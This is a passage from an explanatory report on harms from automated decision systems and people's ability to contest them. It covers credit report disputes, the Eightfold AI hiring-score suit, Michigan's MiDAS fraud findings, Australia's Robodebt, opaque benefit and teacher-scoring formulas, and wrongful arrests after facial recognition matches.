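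Four out of five people who filed a dispute got at least one change. That rate is much higher than for watchlist complaints, where the US government changed the status of 36% of listed complainants after an inquiry, but the consumers had seen their files and had expert help. The result doesn't prove that four in five were right, since a bureau must delete an entry that nobody verifies. Some people may also have lost disputes in which they were right. In 2015, the Commission followed up with 121 participants whose disputes had left something unresolved, and 84 still thought their reports were wrong.

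Complaint figures are more recent but harder to interpret. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which shares responsibility for enforcing the Act, received about 3.2 million complaints in 2024, some 85% of them about credit or other consumer reports. The total had nearly doubled in a year, though the number of errors probably had not. In an earlier CFPB study of complaints about the three national bureaus, the bureaus reported giving relief in nearly 25% of the cases examined from 2019, but in less than 2% of those from 2021. The bureaus said they suspected that many complaints came from credit repair companies rather than consumers. The CFPB thought they were too quick to assume this.

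### Asking the source of the mistake

Consumer lawyers' main criticism is that a dispute often goes back to the company that made the error, with most of the consumer's explanation removed. *Automated Injustice* (National Consumer Law Center, 2009) describes how the credit bureau reduced a consumer's letter to one or two short codes, such as the code for "not his or hers", and sent them to the lender through a shared computer system. The lender then compared what it had reported with its own database. If the database contained the same mistake, the records matched, and the bureau told the consumer that it had verified the debt.

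Checking a disputed item against the lender's records is quick and works well when those records are right and the bureau's copy is wrong or out of date, but it works badly when a thief opened the account or the lender recorded a payment under the wrong name. In those cases the lender's records contain the same error, and the best evidence is usually in the documents the consumer sent. In *Cushman v. Trans Union* (1997), a federal appeals court held that a bureau may have to look beyond the original source if it has reason to doubt that source.

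The system has improved since then. It has been able to transmit documents since 2013. In a 2015 settlement with New York's attorney general, the three bureaus agreed to have trained employees review documents in disputes over fraud and mixed-up files. But regulators were still finding the old problems ten years later. In January 2025, the CFPB ordered Equifax to pay $15 million, partly for ignoring evidence consumers sent, and sued Experian over what it called sham investigations. The court first dismissed claims in the Experian case because they were filed too late, but Orrick's *District court allows CFPB's amended FCRA claims to proceed* (2025) reports that the court allowed an amended version to proceed in October 2025.

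Bureaus defend their process by pointing to the number of disputes they receive. According to the CFPB, Equifax alone handles roughly 765,000 a month. A bureau does not have the contract or the payment history, so it makes sense to ask the lender first. Bureaus also say that credit repair companies send large numbers of form letters disputing accurate debts. The Act gives these companies a reason to do so, because the bureau must delete an entry if the lender misses the deadline, even if the debt is genuine. These letters take time away from disputes about real errors.

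Bureaus are also badly placed to answer some questions. In *Denan v. Trans Union* (2020), the Seventh Circuit held that bureaus do not have to decide whether a loan is legally valid, which is a job for a court. The line between law and fact can be hard to draw. Orrick's *District court allows consumer credit reporting lawsuit to proceed* (2026) describes a woman whose card issuer had credited back her late fees and interest. She says her credit report kept showing a growing balance, and that the three bureaus did not reasonably investigate her disputes. In January 2026, a federal court in Illinois refused to dismiss her case against them.

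The high volume of disputes is a good reason to automate the first check, but a weaker reason to repeat the same check when a consumer comes back with a receipt or a police report. A bureau could send those disputes to a person with the authority to overrule the lender. Credit repair companies' form letters seldom contain such evidence, so this would probably help real victims more than it would help the companies.

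### Does the Act cover a hiring score?

The Act defines a consumer report as any communication by a consumer reporting agency about a person's "character, general reputation, personal characteristics, or mode of living", among other things, if someone will use it to decide on credit, insurance or employment. The definition does not mention computers or credit scores. A consumer reporting agency is a business that regularly assembles or evaluates information about consumers to supply such reports to others.

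On January 20, 2026, two California job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold AI, whose machine-learning software helps employers screen candidates. The National Law Review reports that both applied through web addresses containing Eightfold's name and that neither got an interview. Their complaint alleges that Eightfold gathers data about applicants from outside sources, such as social media and location records, and scores each applicant from 0 to 5 on their "likelihood of success". Employers then often discard the low scorers before anyone reads their applications. Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) adds that the software allegedly labels people with terms such as "team player" or "introvert". The plaintiffs argue that Eightfold sells consumer reports without the notice, access and dispute rights that the Fair Credit Reporting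 Act (FCRA) requires, a claim that does not depend on proving the scores are biased.

Eightfold denies this. In a reply brief summarized in MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026), it describes itself as a software company that neither compiles dossiers from third-party sources nor sells reports. An employer's use of a spreadsheet to rank the same résumés would not make the spreadsheet's maker a credit bureau.

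Whether Eightfold counts as a consumer reporting agency depends largely on where its data come from. If it adds outside facts about an applicant to her file, it acts much like a background-check company. If it analyzes only what she sent to that employer, its comparison of itself to ordinary software is much stronger. The hardest case lies between the two. Eightfold advertises that its model draws on the profiles of more than a billion people, so even a score based only on one applicant's résumé depends on information about many others. In 2024, the CFPB issued guidance that collecting consumer data to train a scoring algorithm could make a company a consumer reporting agency. This reading fits the word "evaluating", but it could also cover much ordinary business software.

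Even if the plaintiffs win, applicants may find a score hard to dispute. They could correct a false fact, such as a job they never held, but a score of 2 out of 5 is a prediction, and no record would show it to be false. The Act's section on file access also does not require an agency to disclose "risk scores or predictors". An employer must give an applicant a copy of the report before rejecting her, and in this case the score may be the main part of the report. She might therefore see the score, but the employer would still be free to reject her.

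According to Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026), the Trump administration withdrew the 2024 guidance in 2025, but this did not change the statute. Eightfold moved the case from state court to federal court, where the plaintiffs will have to satisfy the *Ramirez* rule. They can argue that they are like the 1,853 class members in that case because employers received their scores. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard argument on Eightfold's motion to dismiss on August 4, 2026, and had not ruled by early September.

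## Automated fraud findings in Michigan

Most errors in credit files are unrelated, so correcting one person's file does little for anyone else. In Michigan, by contrast, the state used a single set of rules to wrongly accuse tens of thousands of people of fraud in less than two years. Its Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. Until August 2015, a case could go from first suspicion to a seized tax refund without any employee looking at it. In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, Judge David Lawson of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". The system applied fixed rules and did not learn from data.

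### From a mismatch to a seized refund

A case usually began when an employer disputed a claim or when MiDAS found a mismatch between someone's benefits and their wages. Wage records covered three months at a time, while benefits were weekly, so the software divided each quarter's pay by 13. A dissenting judge gave an example in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.*, a 2023 decision of the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Michigan. A woman draws benefits in January, then finds a job and earns $1,300 in March. Averaging makes it look as if she earned $100 in every week of the quarter, so her January benefits seem improper. Correcting the records would not help her, because her claim and her employer's report are both true and the error is in the averaging.

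The agency then sent the person a questionnaire that did not contain the word "fraud". It asked whether they had intentionally given false information, but answering "no" made no difference. The agency decided the case based on their answer to another question, about why they had believed they were entitled to benefits.

| Response | Result |
|---|---|
| "I needed the money", or someone else had filed or reported for them | Fraud |
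| One of four answers describing a misunderstanding about pay or reporting | Overpayment by mistake, which the person had to repay |
| "Other" | The case left the automatic process |
| No reply by the deadline | Fraud |

An unemployed person who was fully entitled to benefits could truthfully choose "I needed the money". But most of the automated fraud findings came from people who did not reply by the deadline, according to a US Labor Department investigation that the dissent cites. The deadline was 10 days for people who used online accounts. MiDAS searched claims up to six years old, so many of these people had stopped checking their accounts or had moved. A consulting firm, CSG, had advised the agency to make clear that the form concerned fraud and that answering was required, but the agency's new form made neither point clear.

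The agency then sent notices of the fraud finding to the same accounts and addresses, giving people 30 days to appeal. It demanded the benefits back, plus a penalty of up to four times their value and interest of 1% a month. It told Patti Jo Cahoo to repay $7,095 and added a penalty of $28,380. She discovered the full amount on her credit report. If people did not pay, the agency took their tax refunds and then part of their wages. The notices listed a phone number for questions, but state auditors found that more than 90% of calls to it went unanswered.

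Appealing on time did not always stop the collection. According to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the agency accused Grant Bauserman of fraud in December 2014 and billed him for $19,910. He appealed on time through the agency's website, but the agency took his tax refund in June 2015. Only in September did it declare its findings "null and void" and accept that he had been entitled to his benefits. Another claimant, Teddy Broe, missed the appeal deadline because the notices had gone to an online account he no longer used.

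### What the 93% figure covers

In December 2016, Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that a state review had found 93% of the fraud findings it examined to be wrong. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) gives the underlying numbers. MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases between October 2013 and August 2015. The state reviewed 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965.

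The computer alone had handled these cases, so they were not a random sample of those flagged (Associated Press, 2017). The state then began reviewing about 28,000 cases in which staff had some part. By May 2017, it had reviewed roughly half of these and reversed about 44% of those reviewed. The agency's announcement that day put the figure at 47.5%. Human involvement therefore seems to have helped, though the two groups may have differed in other ways. An error rate of nearly half is still very high, perhaps because employees could reach a finding by applying the same rules as the software, such as treating an unanswered form as proof of fraud.

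The 93% also does not mean that nearly everyone in the first group owed nothing. Someone who misreported her wages by mistake had not committed fraud, but she might still have had to repay the extra benefits. The review does not show how much fraud MiDAS missed. Accounts also differ on who carried out the review. Michigan Building Trades credits the agency and the US Labor Department, while the Sixth Circuit's opinions credit the state's Auditor General. The 2023 dissent adds that others have since questioned the figure, but it does not explain why.

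In the worked example of screening a million people, about 91% of flags were wrong because real targets were rare. A similar proportion of MiDAS's fraud findings were wrong, but for a different reason. Fraud requires an intention to deceive, and Lawson found that MiDAS had no programming that could detect it. A higher threshold would not have fixed this, because the software was not measuring intent.

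In August 2017, at the end of the review, WKAR (2017) reported that the state had examined more than 62,000 cases in which people had received a fraud penalty and not appealed. It reversed about 44,000 of them, or 70%. The state found these errors only because it reopened the cases itself; a review limited to appeals would have missed them.

### Refunds first, damages much later

The agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings in August 2015. The following month, a US Labor Department official warned the agency's director that a fraud determination "may not be made by an automated system", and in November the Labor Department formally found that the practice broke federal law. The agency kept using MiDAS, but employees checked fraud findings. To settle a separate lawsuit, *Zynda v. Arwood*, the state agreed to suspend collection and review the old findings. Michigan later passed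 a law against basing a fraud finding solely on a discrepancy a computer identified. By August 2017, the state had dropped criminal charges against 186 people and was refunding $20.8 million.

A refund could not make up for the harm people suffered while they were without the money. Some of the accused said they had lost their homes or gone bankrupt. Bauserman sued the agency for damages in September 2015, and the courts took nearly seven years to decide whether he could claim any.

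The first dispute was over whether the plaintiffs had sued in time. Michigan gives people six months to bring such a claim against the state, and in July 2017 an appeals court threw out the case as too late, counting from the date of the agency's notices. In 2019, the state's supreme court ruled that the six months began when the agency first took a person's money. Under that rule, Bauserman and Broe had met the deadline, but a third plaintiff, Karl Williams, had missed it.

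In July 2022, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled by four votes to three that the state constitution allows damages, even though its due process clause does not mention them, unless the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch of government or another branch already provides an adequate remedy. Justice Cavanagh reasoned that a right nobody can enforce is not really a right. The state argued that claimants already had remedies under its unemployment law. The majority replied that these remedies dealt with disputes over benefits, while Bauserman was complaining about how the state had taken his money. Justice Viviano, dissenting, thought that only the legislature could create a right to damages. He also objected that lawmakers could not tell in advance which remedies the court would consider adequate. That is a reasonable worry for a state writing its budget, though Justice Welch, who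 joined the majority, expected such claims to be rare.

Three months later, the state agreed to pay $20 million.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 2013 | MiDAS begins operating |
| August 2015 | The agency ends fully automated fraud findings |
| September 2015 | Bauserman sues |
| August 2017 | The state finishes its review and is refunding $20.8 million |
| July 2022 | The state supreme court allows claims for damages |
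| October 2022 | The state agrees to a $20 million settlement |
| January 2024 | A judge gives final approval |

Few of the people wrongly accused will share in the $20 million settlement. The agency put their number at about 40,000, according to Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023), but only those who had lost money without a hearing could claim. Michigan Public (2022) reported that eligibility also depended on when the state first took their money. That limit probably follows from the six-month rule, and it excluded some of the earliest victims. Just over 3,000 people are due a payment, about one in thirteen of those wrongly accused, according to WXYZ's *3,000+ Michiganders will finally be reimbursed after wrongfully accused of unemployment fraud*. Fox News reported that lawyers were to receive about $6.5 million, which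 leaves an average of roughly $4,500 for each recipient.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency has since faced a similar complaint. Its *What you need to know about the UIA overpayment lawsuit settlement* (2024) describes a $55 million fund for people the agency told to repay benefits before it had determined whether they had protested or appealed on time.

### Suing officials and contractors

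Federal law generally does not allow people to sue a state itself for damages, so in March 2017 Cahoo and four others sued agency staff and the companies that had worked on MiDAS. Qualified immunity protects officials from paying damages unless earlier cases had clearly established that their conduct was unlawful.

In *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), the Sixth Circuit refused to dismiss the due process claim against the officials. At that stage, the court had to assume that the allegations were true, including that MiDAS had cut off benefits without notice or a hearing. The court held that the officials could not blame the software because "MiDAS did not create itself".

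By June 2023, the evidence showed that the four remaining plaintiffs had all stopped drawing benefits before the agency accused them, and that they had lost money only months or years after it sent its notices. No earlier decision had clearly established that such a procedure was inadequate, so the Sixth Circuit granted the last two officials immunity. Clear precedents are rare in this area because the Mathews test depends heavily on the facts of each case. The dissenting judge argued that the loss had occurred when the agency issued its fraud finding, which would make the questionnaire the only chance to respond beforehand.

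The Michigan Supreme Court had also held that the loss came when the state took the money. This made Bauserman's claim timely, but in Cahoo's case it meant that the agency's notices counted as a warning before the loss, even though many people never saw them. The majority said the undelivered mail might "bring shame to the Agency", but nobody had shown that these two officials were responsible for the mail. When different people design the rules, write the forms and send the letters, it may be impossible to hold any one of them liable for the result. Bauserman avoided this problem by suing the agency.

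The contractors had less protection. In March 2021, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan ruled that a jury could hold both CSG and FAST Enterprises partly responsible. CSG had recommended averaging wages when neither the employer nor the claimant gave usable figures, though it had also recommended that an examiner review the system's decisions. FAST built the software and said it had only followed the agency's instructions. *Contractors Settle Unemployment Fraud Algorithm Lawsuit* (Muyskens, 2024) reports that the plaintiffs dropped the suit in January 2024. Judge Lawson had refused to let them sue on behalf of everyone MiDAS had accused, partly because some people had received notice and others had not.

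### Robodebt

Australia made a similar averaging error on a larger scale. From 2015 to 2019, its Robodebt scheme took welfare recipients' yearly income from tax office records and divided it evenly across the year's 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and claimed benefits for the other six seemed to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, even while unemployed. The government then expected her to disprove the debt, which could mean finding payslips several years old, although the law required the government to prove it. InDaily's *Govt agrees to further $475m robodebt settlement* (2025) reports that a royal commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". The first class action settlement, in 2020, was worth more than A$1.8 billion, mostly in refunds and canceled debts. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, group members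 received about A$112 million in 2022. After an appeal, the government agreed in September 2025 to pay another A$475 million in compensation, and a court approved the deal in June 2026. The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026) says about 125,000 people will share this money, an average of A$3,800 each. An Australian dollar is worth less than a US dollar, so this is well below Michigan's average, but the Australian settlement covers a much larger share of those wrongly accused.

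### Formulas people could not check

A Michigan claimant could have spotted the averaging error herself if her notice had included the words "we divided your first-quarter pay by 13". More complex formulas need more explanation, and courts in Idaho and Texas have considered how much a public body must provide.

The Idaho case, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, concerned adults with developmental disabilities who receive care at home through Medicaid, the public health program for people with low incomes. An assessor visits each person and checks boxes on a form, and the state's software turns the answers into a yearly budget. In 2011, the state began sending notices of lower budgets. The plaintiffs complained of cuts as large as 42%, calculated by a method they were not allowed to see.

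In 2014, Judge Lynn Winmill barred Idaho from cutting budgets without proper notice. The Spokesman-Review's *On Medicaid cuts* (2014) quotes him explaining that the notices listed several factors that might have affected a budget, but did not identify which ones had affected that person's. An appeals court upheld the wider order in 2015. The next year, Winmill held that Idaho "arbitrarily deprives participants of their property rights", and the parties settled. According to The National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho*, the settlement let participants copy all their assessment records, including the book in which the assessor recorded the scores, and required the state to explain budget changes more clearly.

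The same issue came up again when Idaho considered a new assessment tool whose publisher does not let Medicaid recipients read the manual. The state asked for permission to follow that policy, but in September 2023 Judge Candy Dale ruled that keeping the manual from people even during an appeal "defies logic" (ACLU of Idaho, 2023). A publisher might worry that people who have read the manual will tailor their answers to it. Dale rejected an unconditional ban, so the state could perhaps limit that risk by showing people the manual only after their assessment. Participants know how the tool works but do not yet have a better one. According to the ACLU of Idaho's account of *K.W. v. Armstrong*, the state still had no fair replacement in 2024, when the court appointed a special master to speed up the work.

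Houston's school district scored teachers with EVAAS, a statistical method based on their students' test results. The method came from SAS, which was also among the companies sued over MiDAS. Shortly after adopting it in 2012, the district announced a goal of firing 85% of the teachers rated ineffective. SAS treated the method as a trade secret, so neither the teachers nor the district could check a score, as Education Week (2017) notes. The teachers' union sued in 2014.

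In *Houston Federation of Teachers, Local 2415 v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas let the due process claim go to trial. Judge Stephen Smith pointed out that a score could be wrong for many reasons, including a simple data-entry mistake, and that teachers had no way to find out. Explaining the general method would not have been enough, because a teacher would still have had to trust that SAS had calculated the score correctly.

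Smith did not order SAS to reveal anything, and the case settled that October before trial. The district paid $237,000 in legal fees and agreed not to fire teachers over scores they could not independently test or challenge, so it could no longer use the SAS scores to fire anyone. The union said this ended the practice in Houston because no contractor was willing or able to meet the court's standard.

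## Arrests and detentions after AI matches

Michigan at least sent people a notice before taking their tax refunds, though many never saw it. Police do not warn suspects before arresting them, because a guilty person might run or destroy evidence. The usual safeguard is a judge, who signs a warrant only if there is probable cause (reasonable grounds to believe the suspect committed the crime). The judge hears only from the police, so the suspect's protection depends on what the officer puts in the warrant application.

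The software in these cases learned from data, unlike MiDAS or the No Fly List. Developers train facial recognition systems on large collections of photographs and gun detectors on images of weapons.

### How a search finds the wrong face

An officer starts with a probe image, often a still from a security camera. The software turns the face into a set of numbers called a template, compares it with the template of each photo in a database, and gives each comparison a similarity score. It returns the highest-scoring photos as a ranked list, which can include hundreds of faces. The culprit may be well down the list or missing from the database. If he is missing from the database, the list looks much the same even though every result is wrong.

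A similarity score of 93% means that two templates are close on a scale the developer chose, not that there is a 93% chance the photos show the same person. That chance also depends on how clear the probe image is, who is in the database, and how many other people score nearly as high.

Police want a large database because it is more likely to include the culprit, but it also produces more convincing wrong matches when he is missing. Suppose that one photo in a million shows a stranger who looks enough like the culprit to fool a careful officer. A department that searches 10,000 local mugshots will probably find no such photo, and its officers can dismiss the poor likenesses they get. Florida's statewide system, FACES, held more than 38.5 million images in 2022, according to the *First Amended Complaint* (2026) that the American Civil Liberties Union filed for a man whom police wrongly arrested.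 At the same rate, FACES would contain about 38 such photos.

Detectives often test a match by showing a witness the person's photo among "fillers", which are photos of people known to be innocent. If a witness with a hazy memory picks at random from six photos, an innocent suspect has a one in six chance of being chosen. But if a computer selected that suspect from millions of faces because he resembles the culprit, the witness may well choose him almost every time. The problem is worse if the officer picks fillers who resemble the suspect rather than people who match the witness's description of the culprit. The witness then seems to confirm the match, although she has only noticed the likeness that led the software to select him. The ACLU (2024) calls this a "rigged lineup" and says in its complaint that such lineups featured in more than half of the 15 known US cases of wrongful arrest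 after a facial recognition search.

### Detroit's rules after Robert Williams

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family on suspicion of stealing watches from a store. They had run a still from the store's security footage through facial recognition and put his photo in a lineup. A security consultant who had watched the footage but had not witnessed the theft picked him out. Police held Williams for about 30 hours. According to *The Face of Criminality* (Jones, 2026), officers showed him two of the images after he had spent a night in custody. The city had no policy on facial recognition when police ran the search, according to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*.

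Williams sued in 2021. In June 2024, the city settled with him for $300,000 without admitting liability, according to ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*. The city also agreed to new police rules, which the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (2024) makes enforceable for four years.

| Stage | What Detroit police must do |
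|---|---|
| Before a search | Be investigating a homicide, robbery, sexual assault, aggravated assault or first-degree home invasion, and reject images that are too poor |
| Before passing on a lead | Have two examiners and a supervisor approve it |
| Before a lineup | Have independent, reliable evidence against the suspect, and use only witnesses who saw the culprit in person |
| Before an arrest or warrant request | Have further independent evidence beyond the lead and the lineup, and get written approval from two commanding officers |
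| When requesting a warrant | Attach a report on the lead that describes any flaws in the probe image |
| When prosecutors file charges | Give them the reports on the search |

The first rule alone would have protected Williams, because shoplifting is not on the list of crimes. The report must also state how many other photos of the suspect the database holds. If it holds five and the search matched only one, something about that photo, such as its angle, may explain the match.

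Requiring independent evidence matters more than adding sign-offs, because extra reviewers who compare the same two photos can confirm only that the faces are alike. The police department told Michigan Public that it had created a policy with three sign-offs after the Williams case, according to *It didn't make sense at all* (2024). In February 2023, police nonetheless arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, over a carjacking after a search produced her photo and the victim picked her from a lineup.

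Under the new rules, police cannot arrest even the real robber if their only evidence is a search match and the victim's recognition of him. Detroit accepted this drawback because the same two pieces of evidence could easily implicate an innocent person.

The settlement also required an audit of every case between February 22, 2017 and August 10, 2023 in which a facial recognition lead was followed by an arrest or a warrant. Auditors had 180 days to check whether police had used a lineup and what independent evidence they had. If police had no independent evidence, the department had to notify the prosecutor. As with Michigan's review of its fraud findings, the audit could cover people who had never complained. It might also cover people who had pleaded guilty. A lawyer for Williams told ABC News that a match and a lineup result together put the accused under heavy pressure to do so. However,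 the agreement does not require anyone to tell the people who were arrested, so they depend on the prosecutor to act.

### Three arrests now in court

Robert Dillon, Angela Lipps and Alain Vizcay Osorio are suing over arrests in 2024 or 2025. None of the cases has gone to trial, and much of what is publicly known about them comes from the plaintiffs' complaints.

In November 2023, a man tried to lure a girl under 12 out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. The ACLU alleges that an officer photographed the security footage on a computer screen with his phone, and that a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran the blurry photo through facial recognition. The sergeant reported "a 93% match" to Dillon, a crab fisherman who lived more than 300 miles away.

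The investigating officer phoned Dillon the same day. Dillon said he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and had a scar running from his hairline to his nose. The call gave him a warning and a chance to respond eight months before his arrest, which few suspects get. It did not help him, because only the officer heard his answer, and the officer was already convinced of Dillon's guilt and had told him so.

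Other evidence also pointed away from Dillon. Weeks before the search, the restaurant's manager had told the officer by phone that the culprit was a regular customer. In January 2024, the officer learned that license plate readers had not recorded either of Dillon's vehicles in the county on or around the day of the crime. But that same month the manager, who had been busy during the incident, picked Dillon's photo and wrote that she was "100%" sure. According to the complaint, the warrant application included the match and the manager's identification but left out the phone call, the plate search and the distance to Dillon's home. These facts didn't prove him innocent, since he could have come in someone else's car, but a judge who knew them might have asked for more evidence. Dillon spent the night in jail after a deputy arrested him on August 26, 2024. Prosecutors dropped the charges 59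 days after the arrest.

Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, spent nearly six months in jail. In spring 2025, a woman used fake IDs to steal from banks around Fargo, North Dakota. ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026) reports that an investigator in neighboring West Fargo searched with the photo on one of the IDs and found Lipps's social media picture. That search could at best identify the person pictured on the ID, who might not be the thief. Bank cameras had filmed the thief, and Lipps says in her complaint that the two women differ in build, facial features and tattoos. WFMD's *Grandmother sues after alleged AI facial recognition error* (2026) adds that Fargo police allegedly presented the lead as a positive identification.

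Police arrested Lipps at gunpoint in July 2025. She says she spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail without an interview, though alleged probation violations unrelated to the case also had to be resolved before she could be moved to North Dakota. Courts in the arresting state generally do not examine the evidence before sending someone to another state, so an error that a detective could check in an afternoon may go unexamined for months. In North Dakota, Lipps could not pay a $100,000 bond. She was released on Christmas Eve, after she and her lawyer produced bank records showing that she had been in Tennessee at the time of the crimes.

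Fargo's police chief conceded in March 2026 that there had been "investigative errors" and that officers should not have used the facial recognition tool. The city still denies Lipps's allegations and has asked a federal judge to dismiss her $10 million suit, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026).

In an early ruling, a federal judge found that Osorio can sue the detective who had him jailed. *Federal Judge Rules Detective Can Be Sued for Jailing Man*, from the newsletter Uniting Now (2026), gives the fullest account of his arrest. In August 2024, a man tried to cash a fake check at a bank in Florence, Kentucky. A facial recognition search of the bank's footage returned an old booking photo of Osorio, who lived in Nebraska, and the Facebook profile of a different man. At least one of the two matches had to be wrong,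 but the detective settled on Osorio. His warrant request cited "investigatory tools" without mentioning the software, so the judge who reviewed it had no reason to ask how reliable the software was. Osorio spent 15 days in jail in January 2025. Prosecutors dropped the charges that May, after he proved that he had been at work in Nebraska.

In November 2026, Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss Osorio's suit. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) quotes his view that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also denied the detective qualified immunity, but the detective can raise it again once both sides have produced their evidence. The judge had to take the allegations as true at this stage, as in Patti Cahoo's case.

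### A canceled alert at a Maryland school

In October 2025, a gun-detection system at Kenwood High School in Maryland flagged a student's bag of Doritos as a firearm with 90% confidence. School safety staff and a police representative looked at the alert, saw no weapon and canceled it. More than 10 minutes later, the principal forwarded an image from the alert to the school's police officer, and armed officers then detained and searched four students. An independent investigation found that the alert was canceled before anyone called the police, according to International Business Times' *AI Flagged Doritos Bag As Gun With 90% Confidence* (2026). The students sued the school district, police officers and an AI company in November 2026.

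False alarms are inevitable when a camera scans thousands of students for a very rare weapon. In this case, staff checked the alert and corrected the error within minutes, far faster than any appeal could have. But canceling the alert did not stop the principal from sending the image, and the officers who acted on it had not taken part in the check. A system could prevent this by marking every copy of the image as canceled, or by letting only the people who review alerts call the police.

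### Are leads treated as leads?

Police argue that most investigations start from weak leads, and that detectives would be foolish to ignore every anonymous tip because a tip can name the wrong person. In their view, facial recognition supplies a name when detectives have none, and ordinary detective work then shows whether it is the right one.

A Cleveland murder case shows how a match can help police investigate. After a shooting in February 2024, police used a search by Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, to identify Qeyeon Tolbert as a suspect. They then got a search warrant and found what prosecutors say was the murder weapon. The state argued that the match was only one part of a larger investigation, according to Biometric Update's *Ohio case could redefine legal standards for police use of facial recognition*.

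The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs FACES, says the system's results are "never 'matches'" and that officers must establish probable cause independently. In ABC News' *Man sues law enforcement* (2026), the office blames Dillon's arrest solely on any officer who ignored this. Dillon first sued the Pinellas sheriff along with the other defendants, but his amended complaint no longer names the sheriff.

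Written rules did not prevent these arrests. The police departments in Florence and Jacksonville Beach both had policies that treated search results only as leads, and Clearview requires its customers to do the same. If the complaints are accurate, officers treated the results as identifications anyway. Vague wording is part of the problem. Jacksonville Beach told officers to rely on the agency's "own identity determination" but did not explain what that involved, so an officer could easily have thought that a lineup was enough.

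Jacksonville's sheriff, whose office ran the facial recognition search in Dillon's case, has said he would probably throw out an officer who offered a facial recognition hit as probable cause. But the ACLU alleges that the same office later arrested Jalil Richardson, of Charlotte, North Carolina, after another wrong match. Richardson was in jail for nearly three months before prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026.

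A police policy may also fail to cover searches that someone else ran. ACLU of Maryland (2026) describes the case of Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma woman whom police wrongly arrested. Detectives in Montgomery County had learned of her from a bank's fraud investigator, who had received her name through an alert that drew on facial recognition. When a name has passed through several people, a detective may not know how weak the original match was.

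The known cases are nearly all failures, because nobody sues when an officer checks a lead and drops it, so they do not show how often officers break the rule. Fifteen wrongful arrests is a small number given that at least 196 agencies had access to FACES alone in 2022, but it is probably an undercount. Police arrested Kimberlee Williams in 2021, and her case became public only in April 2026. If officers leave the software out of their paperwork, an innocent person may never learn why they became a suspect. Detroit's police now report the number of searches and leads to a civilian board each week. This gives outsiders a total, but the report does not have to include how many leads were wrong.

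A workable rule would require police to corroborate a match with evidence that could have contradicted it, such as phone location records or a receipt. A lineup built around a lookalike would not qualify. In Dillon's case, the culprit seems to have ordered his food online or through an app, which would have left an account or payment record. The complaint alleges that police never asked McDonald's for it.

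### After the charges are dropped

People who are still facing charges first need to know that police used facial recognition. With the full list of candidates and their scores, a defense lawyer can show that the software also returned other people, and can explain to a jury why the witness's choice means little. Detroit's settlement requires police and prosecutors to tell the defense when they have used the technology. A model policy from the Kentucky Justice and Public Safety Cabinet has departments keep records of every search, in line with the rules on evidence that might help the accused. Elsewhere, defendants may have to fight for the records. In 2015, Jacksonville police used FACES to identify Willie Allen Lynch in a $50 drug sale, although the software had assigned the match low confidence. The ACLU says he could not get enough information before his trial to challenge the match.

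Courts can punish concealment by excluding evidence. In the Cleveland case, the ACLU of Ohio objects that police got the search warrant without telling the judge they had used facial recognition. A trial judge excluded the evidence from the search, and the state appealed. But exclusion mostly helps defendants when police found something incriminating, and they found nothing on Osorio.

An innocent person's main remedy is a suit for damages, and being picked from a lineup can make that suit much harder to win. In August 2025, a judge ruled for the Detroit detective whom Porcha Woodruff had sued. Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest* (2025) reports that Woodruff had not shown a lack of probable cause, because the victim had picked her from a lineup and the detective was not immediately aware of evidence that would have ruled her out.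 Her lawyer planned to appeal.

The rulings on Woodruff and Osorio are consistent, because Osorio alleges that the detective did nothing to confirm the match. Together, however, they give officers an incentive to show a lookalike's photo to a witness, which adds little reliable evidence but may protect the officer from liability. Detroit's rules now forbid an arrest on that basis, but a department's rules do not decide what the Constitution requires.

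Dillon also has to overcome a lineup. He will probably have to show that the officer deliberately or recklessly left facts out of the application, and that a complete application would not have established probable cause. To hold a city liable, a plaintiff must also show that its policies or poor training caused the violation, not just that one of its officers did wrong. Dillon and Lipps both devote part of their complaints to training for this reason.

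Damages do not remove an arrest from a person's record. Dillon spent nearly a year clearing his, with help from the ACLU. His mugshot stayed on a county website until a television reporter intervened, and copies remained on other sites. He believes that his photos are still in the database that produced the false match and that he cannot have them removed. A wrongful arrest can add to the problem, because a new booking photo gives the software another image to match. Deleting the photos of everyone police have cleared would prevent this, but Florida's database also includes driver's license pictures, which the state has other reasons to keep. A note about the false match on Dillon's entry would at least warn the next officer whose search returned his face.

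## Insurance denials and their appeals

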